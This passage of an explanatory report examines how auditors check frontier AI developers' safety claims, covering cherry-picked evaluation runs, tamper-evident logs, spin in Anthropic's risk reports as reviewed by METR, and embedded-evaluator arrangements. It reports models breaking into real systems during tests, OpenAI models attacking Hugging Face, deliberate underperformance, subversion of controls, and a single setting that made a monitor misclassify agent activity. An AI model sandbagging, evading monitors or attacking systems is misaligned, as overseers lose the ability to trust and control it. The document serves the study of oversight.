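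LMArena is right about the margin of error. Each copy's score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain a gap of 17. But a developer that submits many near-identical variants and keeps the top score exploits this chance variation. LMArena's answer about fresh votes is good, because votes that played no part in the choice will expose a lucky score. Singh and colleagues wanted every score to remain public, but under its May 2025 policy, LMArena still gives scores for unreleased models only to their developers. If a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the site marks the released model's score "provisional" until it receives 2,000 new votes.

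A developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities has an incentive to publish only the lowest score. Suppose it tries 20 equally valid set-ups, with different prompts and tools, and the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lowest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so publishing only that one understates the average by about 7.5 points (1.87 × 4). If the average were 52% and the threshold 50%, the developer would typically report about 44.5% and declare the model safely below the threshold. Each additional set-up adds less distortion, so the understatement is about 4.7 points with five set-ups and only about 10 with 100.

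Even the average may understate the risk. A criminal who wants help from a model will keep whichever prompts and tools work best, and the highest of the 20 scores would typically be about 7.5 points above the average. The published score could then be 15 points below what the model can do for a skilled user. LMArena's defence of picking the best variant doesn't apply here, because testing a model badly doesn't make it safer. It would apply if the developer had trained 20 different models and released the least dangerous.

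If the published low score was only luck, an auditor will probably discover this by running the same set-up again. A rerun won't reveal that the set-up itself was poor, so the auditor will have to find the other 19 scores to check for that.

### Sampling from a list of runs

For that the auditor needs a list of every run, including the failed, abandoned and repeated ones. A developer may have thousands, far too many to examine individually, but a random sample can be enough. If a fraction f of the runs on the list are unfavourable and missing from the report, a sample of n runs will include at least one of them with probability

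1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the runs fit that description, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This formula assumes a long list. If the list has only 200 runs, the chance rises to about 97%, because each run the auditor rules out leaves fewer to search.

The rarer the omissions, the larger the sample the auditor needs. For a 95% chance of finding at least one unfavourable run that was left out, the auditor needs to check 299 runs if such omissions make up 1% of the total, and about 3,000 if they make up 0.1%. A single alarming run can matter more than a hundred unremarkable ones, and a random sample of 59 from a list of 1,000 has only a 6% chance of including it. A sensible auditor therefore examines every run of the tests most relevant to a threshold and samples the rest. The auditor, rather than the developer, has to choose the sample,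 and must do so after the developer has handed over the list and can no longer change it.

Deciding what counts as an omission takes judgement, because most runs don't belong in a report. Software crashes, someone mistypes a setting, or a grader turns out to be broken. Developers who say a run was faulty are often right, but this is also the easiest excuse for leaving out a bad result. The auditor can ask whether staff marked the run as faulty before or after they saw the score, and whether they also excluded favourable runs with the same fault.

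### Checking that the list is complete

An auditor who samples from a developer's list of runs cannot find unfavourable runs that were left off it, and a list can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a case. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

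The fourth incident wasn't among the 141,000 transcripts, so no sample of them could have revealed it. Anthropic discovered its own mistake only when it had to assemble the records for an outsider. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

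To test for missing entries, financial auditors typically start from a record outside the ledger, such as a delivery note, and look for the matching entry. An AI auditor can do the same with runs mentioned in staff messages, meeting notes or interviews, checking whether each is on the developer's list. The sampling formula applies here too. If 5% of all runs are missing from the list, then among 59 runs picked at random from an independent source, there is a 95% chance that at least one is missing from the list. Outside sources are rarely random samples, because people write messages about the runs that surprised them. This bias helps the auditor, since those are the runs a developer might want to leave out.

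Computing records provide a broader check. The software that schedules jobs on a developer's processors normally records who used how many and for how long. If these records show 10,000 processor-hours charged to safety testing but the listed runs account for only 9,400, the developer has to explain the other 600. Invoices can similarly reveal unlisted work by outsiders. For example, a study of whether a model helps amateurs with laboratory tasks requires someone to pay for participants, supervisors and supplies.

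Totals like these reveal a large hidden study more easily than a small one. A test of a few hundred questions may use too little computing to change the rounded total. Staff may also have run tests inside a training job or on another team's account, so the auditor needs records for the whole company, not just the safety team.

Logs are better evidence if the developer sets them up before testing. The testing software can give each run a serial number when the run starts, before anyone knows the score, so that a deleted run leaves a gap in the sequence. To make later renumbering detectable, the developer can include in each entry a cryptographic hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. Nobody can then alter or remove an old entry without changing every later code. The developer sends the latest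 code to the auditor each day, and the auditor can check afterwards that the log still matches the codes it received.

A hash doesn't reveal what is in the log, so the method suits a company that needs to keep its logs confidential. A developer could register a test plan the same way, by sending the auditor the plan's hash before testing and the plan itself afterwards. But a developer could register ten different plans and later produce only the one that turned out well, so the auditor should count the hashes and insist on seeing the matching document for each.

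None of this ensures that every run is logged. An employee with a copy of the model can ask it a few hundred questions outside the official software, at negligible cost. To guard against such runs, the auditor depends on access controls that limit who can copy a model, and on the employee's colleagues who know about the test and are willing to mention it.

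## How auditors detect favourable wording and presentation

A developer can log every run and publish every result and still mislead readers by describing the results too favourably. An auditor who suspects this must compare each sentence with the data behind it and judge whether the wording is fair, because there is no missing document to find. Medical researchers have the most practice at this kind of checking.

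### How medical researchers measure spin

*Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*, a review of cancer trials, describes spin as reporting that distorts how readers interpret a result and suggests success that the trial did not show. Typically, the trial's main outcome shows no significant benefit, so the writers emphasise a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients who did better.

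In 2010, Boutron and colleagues published a method for identifying and classifying spin. They applied it to 72 published trials in which the main outcome showed no statistically significant difference between treatments. Since they knew the main result was not a success, they could look for wording that made it sound like one. According to *“Spin” in wound care research*, they found spin in the main text of 44 papers (61%) and in the abstracts of 49 (68%).

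Later counts in other fields are similar or higher. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 31 of 59 such papers, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* in 40 of 51 abstracts. The most common technique in the results sections of the dentistry abstracts was to compare patients with their own condition before treatment, although the trial was meant to compare them with another group. A developer does something similar if it reports that a new model behaves better than the last one when the question is whether the new model is safe enough.

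Some researchers claim that two treatments are equally good because their trial found no significant difference, when the trial may simply have been too small to detect one. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* counted six such claims among 78 acupuncture trials, so this is one of the rarer kinds of spin in medicine. It is probably the most important kind for AI, because a developer arguing that a model is safe usually hopes to find no evidence of danger. The developer can then present that lack of evidence as showing that the model is not dangerous, even if the search was poor.

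Registering a trial in advance does less to prevent favourable wording than to prevent missing results. In the acupuncture trials, 48% of those registered in advance had spin in the abstract's conclusion, compared with 65% of unregistered ones. With only about 26 trials in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

Spin can also occur without a sponsor. The obstetrics study found no association between spin and funding source, though 59 papers are too few to rule one out. Cochrane's larger review, however, found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often. Boutron and colleagues wrote that spin could come from ignorance, unconscious bias or "wilful intent to deceive". An auditor usually can't tell which, but can show that a sentence claims too much without knowing the cause.

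### Checks for a risk report

An auditor can adapt Boutron's method by asking similar questions about every sentence that matters to a risk report's conclusion. The auditor can't apply the method directly because a risk report has no single main outcome with a significance test.

- *Is the conclusion stronger than the evidence?* The auditor puts the sentence in the summary beside the matching passage in the body and the data behind both, and looks for confidence that grows along the way.
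- *Could the question have produced a worrying answer?* If people with a worrying view had to choose the same answer as people with a reassuring one, their answers can't support a reassuring conclusion.
- *Did the developer treat reassuring and worrying answers alike?* Rechecking only the worrying ones biases the total, even if every recheck is honest.
- *Does the public text match the private one?* A company may have good reasons to withhold a figure, but they don't justify sounding more certain in public than in private.

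### The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". This is the risk that AI could speed up technical research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to cause a catastrophe if the AI also had dangerous goals. Anthropic argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to automating such research.

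Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show what its models could not do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail, including wording that Anthropic had shared only privately.

In the most important question, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. If all 16 staff had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option for a chance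 below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's presentation might have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. The title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the stricter level of protections that the survey would help rule in or out. The key question appeared in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. An employee who did expect them would have had to contradict the form. METR rated this as a minor issue.

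Anthropic then reported the answers a little too strongly. It had asked staff to assume "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but left out "modest" when it described the result. Readers would have thought that staff doubted the model could do the job even with major improvements, which Anthropic had not asked about.

A reader without private access could find a similar difference between the summary and the body. In the body, on page 58, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" full automation of research, and that this was enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". The summary table near the front described the model as "far from" full automation and the risk as "very low". Both changes are small, but they make the report more reassuring in the part that more people read.

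### Following up only the worrying answers

Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five of the 16 staff did not at first choose the "unlikely" answer. It had contacted the five by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model when they reconsidered. The risk report then stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

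That sentence was wrong for one of the five, who never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well be right, but it then had no answer from this employee and counted the missing answer as a "no". METR rated the miscount as a significant issue and supplied a more accurate version, which said that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50%.

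Asking only the five people who gave worrying answers to reconsider was a problem even if every conversation was fair, because it could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. If one in five people in each group had misread the question, following up only the five worrying answers would reduce the count to four. Following up the 11 reassuring answers as well would turn about two of them into worrying ones, bringing the count to about six.

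Anthropic could have avoided this by clarifying the question and sending it to all 16 again. METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.

### What 16 answers can show

The strength of the survey's evidence also depends on how one counts the responses. The right-hand column below gives an upper limit on the share of similar staff who would give a worrying answer. If the true share were at that limit, a sample of the same size would contain no more worrying answers than this one 5% of the time.

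| Way of counting | Worrying answers | Upper limit for all similar staff |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 (31%) | 55% |
| After follow-up, as Anthropic reported them | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| After follow-up, leaving out the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| After follow-up, counting the missing answer as worrying | 1 of 16 (6%) | 26% |

The 17% comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, where p is the share of staff who believe that the model met the threshold. A result of 0 of 16 is therefore compatible with one employee in six believing this. The calculation assumes that Anthropic chose the 16 at random and that they answered independently. If they all worked on similar tasks, the uncertainty is larger.

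More importantly, the 17% is an upper limit on the share of staff who hold an opinion, not on the probability that the model is dangerous. All of Anthropic's staff could agree and be mistaken for the same reason, such as having used the model for only a short time. A much bigger survey would lower the limit without fixing this. METR doubted that staff could judge such questions well, partly because programmers in its own earlier trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it can do. It recommended that Anthropic report what access the participants had and for how long.

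To extend the survey's findings to research in every field, Anthropic also assumed that AI would automate AI research before research in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also objected that AI could be dangerous without fully automating research. Progress could become much faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic could therefore have been wrong about the risk even if its staff were right that Opus 4.6 wouldn't replace a researcher.

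### Correct wording and a weak argument

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the report as it stood on April 27, 2026, and the updated one allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR dropped its objections to the miscount and the missing word "modest" but kept its objections to the 50% answer option, the reliance on staff opinion and the inference from AI research to other fields. METR still found the report's evidence inadequate after allowing for the corrections.

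An auditor who only edits a developer's sentences can do harm, because the corrected report seems more careful and readers may trust its conclusion more, even though the evidence has not changed.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, relying substantially on outside evidence from its own tests and from months of public use. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which made METR somewhat less worried. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical.

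METR also found that the public report's summaries of the survey and of Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress were generally consistent with what METR had learned in private. The miscount was an exception, but it seems unlikely to have been an attempt to deceive METR, because Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR found a larger difference between public and private wording when it reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026. By then the question was how close AI had come to doubling the pace of progress, which was Anthropic's early warning threshold.

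In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

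The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, well below the threshold of two. As an illustration, if the estimate were 1.97 and its error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true factor was above two would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not enough to justify an unqualified "not yet".

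Anthropic did give the public some warning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal benchmarks were not keeping up well with its models. The admission was useful, but it didn't indicate how close the estimate was to two, since almost any number is compatible with being less confident than in February, when the risk was "very low".

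An auditor can test a sentence like this by imagining that the result had fallen slightly on the other side of the threshold. If the estimate had been 2.03 with the same uncertainty, would Anthropic have written that AI was "already" speeding up its research by a factor of two? If it would have preferred "about two, but we are unsure", it should have described the actual estimate of 1.97 the same way.

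Anthropic could have withheld its estimate, since even an approximate figure might help competitors, and still written that it was unsure whether it had reached a factor of two. Competitors would have gained little from this, and the public would have learned the most important fact, because the passage was meant to say whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

In November, METR judged it plausible that the July models had crossed this threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger is serious. Anthropic had said in August that it was below the threshold. It made the "may imminently" statement to investors, which Cotra reported, in the same week as METR's review.

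Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. So by November, the company and its auditor agreed that the speedup was close to a factor of two and that nobody could measure it precisely. The public report had given readers a more definite statement almost twelve weeks earlier.

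METR's own wording needs the same scrutiny. METR gave no probability for "plausible", which could mean 20% or 60%, so a reader can't tell how strongly it disagreed with Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also simplified a separate METR measurement, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It left out that the measurement covered only well-specified tasks, had wide uncertainty, and compared the recent pace with a period going back to March 2024.

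### How much is judgment

Some findings about wording are matters of fact. Anyone with the questionnaire and the answers can confirm that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" and left out the word "modest". Other findings depend on how people react. METR thought the survey's title might have influenced staff, but nobody tested this. Careful auditors could also disagree about whether "not yet by a factor of 2" is misleading, because that depends on what readers take it to mean.

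An auditor can make the disputable findings easier to check by using more than one reader. In the obstetrics study, two researchers assessed each paper independently. Two auditors could likewise grade each claim in a risk report independently and publish how often they agreed. METR publishes one shared set of grades for each claim, not each reviewer's grades, so readers can't see whether its staff disagreed.

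The rate at which two readers agree can overstate their consistency. If each judges 70% of the claims to be fair, they will agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on 80%, they achieve only about half of the possible improvement over chance (Cohen's kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52). A low kappa would mean that the findings depended heavily on who read the claims. It would help if at least one reader didn't know the auditor's overall view of the risk, because people who already think a model is safe may forgive an overconfident sentence about it.

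Auditors can also write the sentence they would have accepted, as METR did for the survey result. This makes a complaint about tone specific. Readers can compare the two versions and decide whether the difference matters. The developer has to adopt the new sentence or explain what is wrong with it.

An auditor can test whether a staff survey's wording affects the answers by giving a randomly chosen half of the staff a neutral version. A survey of 16 people is too small for this. Even if the original wording cut the share of worrying answers from 50% to 25%, the auditor would expect about four worrying answers from the eight people given the neutral version and two from the eight given the original, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the auditor would need about 58 people for each version.

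Language models could do some of the reading, since people take a long time to compare thousands of sentences with their evidence. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report and published the specific criticisms it produced. But nobody knew in advance which faults the draft contained, so the exercise couldn't show how many the model had missed. To measure that, an auditor could take passages that people had already checked, strengthen some of the claims beyond their evidence, and count how many altered claims the model found and how many sound ones it flagged. Repeating the test with another company's name on the same passages would show whether the model was lenient towards its own developer.

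A model's false alarm rate would matter as much as its detection rate. Suppose a risk report contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 are overstated, and a model catches 90% of the overstated claims but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 18 overstated claims and 49 sound ones. An auditor could check these 67 passages by hand in a few days, and shouldn't publish the model's list before doing so.

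## What auditors are allowed to see

METR could criticise the design of Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had shown it the questionnaire. Readers of the public report had only Anthropic's summary of the answers. Most of an auditor's checks also depend on access to a particular model, record or person, and the developer decides whether to grant it.

### Which claims each kind of access can test

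Anyone with an account can test a claim that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but people outside the company need to see documents and talk to people to test a claim that staff followed the release policy.

| What the auditor can see | A claim the auditor can check | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The released model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request | What the model could do without its safeguards |
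| The model without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | That this is the model the company actually uses |
| The model's written reasoning | The model did not recognise the test or hold back | That training did not teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning |
| Weights and training checkpoints | A little further training would not bring out a dangerous ability | That the developer has supplied every version that matters |
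| Training and test data | The model had not already seen the test questions | That the data are complete |
| Internal documents and messages | The risk report matches what staff knew | Anything that staff did not write down |
| Staff interviews | The company makes decisions the way its policy describes | That the people interviewed are candid and well informed |

The public product reveals little about the worst a model could do, because its safeguards block the requests that would show this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to test versions without safeguards. They also want high limits on how many requests an auditor can send, since it takes many attempts to find out what a model can do.

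A model's raw reasoning is more sensitive, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for its report on early 2026.

An auditor with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can train the model further or examine the signals inside it as it produces an answer. These signals may help the auditor detect when a model is deliberately underperforming and its written reasoning doesn't mention this. The developer can let the auditor run these experiments on the company's own machines, so the auditor doesn't need to take away a copy of the weights.

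Some faults are in the company's systems rather than its models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports METR's finding that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

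An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about one model, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may have dozens of versions in use, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may have tested the safest one. The developer may also loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, which changes what the same model can do. To draw conclusions about the whole company, the auditor needs a list of its systems and access to some of them.

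### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor sees and how much they have to trust the developer. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if developers adopted the scale.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor assumes |
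|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, including its reasoning and versions with safeguards off; some documents and interviews with key staff | The developer's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | The developer is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical |
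| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independently chosen teams; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Almost nothing about the developer's honesty |

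An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but is not equipped to find anything the company has hidden on purpose. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests and relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. Brundage and colleagues believe this is enough to detect careless work and cherry-picked results. But they also expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing use on trust, so an AAL-2 auditor may miss both if the developer's list of runs is incomplete.

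An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment but could still miss a sophisticated deception in which the developer tampers with the monitoring itself. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-resourced developer that is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to inspections under arms-control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

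They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which could mean, for example, those that in the past year have produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

The paper leaves open who should undergo AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits, because many factors bear on that choice. Neither level was feasible when the paper appeared. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but calls both dates uncertain. It very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

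Real audits don't exactly match the levels of the scale. In its autumn study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, METR relied on interviews and internal data, much as an AAL-2 auditor would. But it did not test the unreleased models, although even an AAL-1 auditor tests the system under audit. A single grade would not show this difference, so an auditor should also list what it saw and what information it took from the company.

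### Seven questions for an embedded assessment

Brundage and colleagues describe how deep an audit should go. Charnock and colleagues cover the practical arrangements for auditors who work inside the company. They define embedded access by comparison with the access of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Naming these roles is useful because access varies between employees, so "employee-like" alone could mean a receptionist's access or a chief scientist's.

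There are two short precedents. METR spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring. In July and August 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The investigators could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

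The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle in advance, and recommends an answer to each.

- *What can evaluators examine?* At a minimum, they should examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models are aligned, from training through to use.
- *How do they gather information?* They should have access to infrastructure, staff and documents. The developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator what that reason is.
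- *How long does the assessment last?* It should be continuous. Periodic reviews of flexible length are acceptable only as an interim measure.
- *When does it take place?* Serious incidents and major changes should trigger targeted investigations in addition to the continuous work. The paper also lists unannounced visits as an option.
- *What terms govern it?* The parties should agree in advance on access rights, security, legal protection and the evaluator's independence.
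- *What do evaluators publish?* They should publish a detailed report at least every quarter.
- *Who hears about serious problems?* A named senior employee should answer for the company's response. Unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government body if that fails.

Who has to justify a decision about access probably matters most when the auditor is gathering information, because nobody can list in advance everything an auditor will need. During the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. An auditor can pursue a lead like this by default if the developer has to justify each refusal, but if the auditor has to justify each request, the developer can delay the work by answering slowly.

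Brundage and colleagues also propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Without such a rule, a company with something to hide might prefer an auditor's complaint about access to an accurate finding.

### The September pledges and the autumn agreements

Amodei proposed in September that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

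Anthropic's arrangement with METR is fairly close to Amodei's description. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools and systems is almost equal to that of the company's own risk assessment team. That is nearly the standard Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

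METR has this access only as long as Anthropic allows it. Gyges (2026) raised this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the arrangement was announced, and contrasted METR with a bank supervisor, whom a bank can't send away. A company could end the access when an auditor most needed it, although this doesn't affect what METR can find while it has access.

OpenAI instead gave each of its four assessors a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Their subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. As Mowshowitz reports, Apollo will assess four claims:

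1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, some of them unreleased, and the computing power to test them. Apollo will also get relevant training data, records of changes made during training, test results, the monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, and conversations with researchers.

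This access matches the claims well. Apollo can use the training data and records to check the claim about incentives, and the checkpoints to run its own tests. The claim about internal use is harder to check, because the flagged behaviour includes only what the monitors caught. If a model makes three attempts and a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, there is a one in eight chance that it flags none of them (0.5³). Apollo therefore has to establish how good the monitors are before it can rely much on a clean record, and it should also sample activity that they did not flag.

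METR has a narrower role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within those limits. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

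Transluce's pilot is the shortest, running for six weeks from early December. Transluce will review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, many transcripts, and the company's safety case documents, which argue from evidence that its models are safe enough. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

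Critics say none of this is what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance, and it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and was later fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

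OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. OpenAI has also presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge.

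The critics are right about the pledge, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but that doesn't settle whether the terms are adequate. An auditor can test a specific claim about one training run without reading the whole company's messages. But the auditor also needs to find problems that nobody has identified, and restrictions on messages and conversations hinder that work most. An employee who knows about an unreported test may well be someone OpenAI did not think to put on the list. OpenAI also set the agenda early. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors by September 22.

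### Theft, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they show auditors. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Attackers have also targeted auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it described both incidents as near-misses.

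These incidents are an argument for having auditors work in the developer's office. A remote auditor needs credentials that work over the internet, which a thief can also use. An auditor on site can use the developer's own computers, so the weights and documents never have to leave. Other industries have long done this. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, the other side's experts may have to read source code on a guarded computer and cannot take copies away.

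Even an auditor who works on company hardware could remember how a developer trains its models and later take that knowledge to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, similar to the year that some senior American bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator might be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move directly to a competitor.

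Protecting a company's secrets conflicts with letting auditors find problems, and good contracts can't fully remove the conflict. Charnock and colleagues count informal contact among the benefits of working on site, because staff may mention assumptions and weaknesses that no document records. They also list overheard conversations as a risk to trade secrets, and suggest keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work. Stricter separation reduces informal contact, so auditors lose some of the benefit of being on site. A reasonable compromise would be to put tighter limits on what auditors can take out of the building than on what they can see inside it.

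A company may also fear that an auditor's notes will end up in court. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While audits remain voluntary, developers that invite auditors in take on a legal risk that more secretive rivals avoid. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators warn the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They accept that developers must bear much of the remaining risk, because an audit has to be able to uncover embarrassing facts to be worth doing.

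The staff time an audit takes is a weaker objection for a large developer. Someone has to vet the auditors, set up their machines and answer their questions, but companies do most of this for every new employee. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work further. Auditors' time is scarcer, because few organisations can do these assessments and anyone they embed with one developer is unavailable to test models elsewhere. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

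### Checking a model without seeing it

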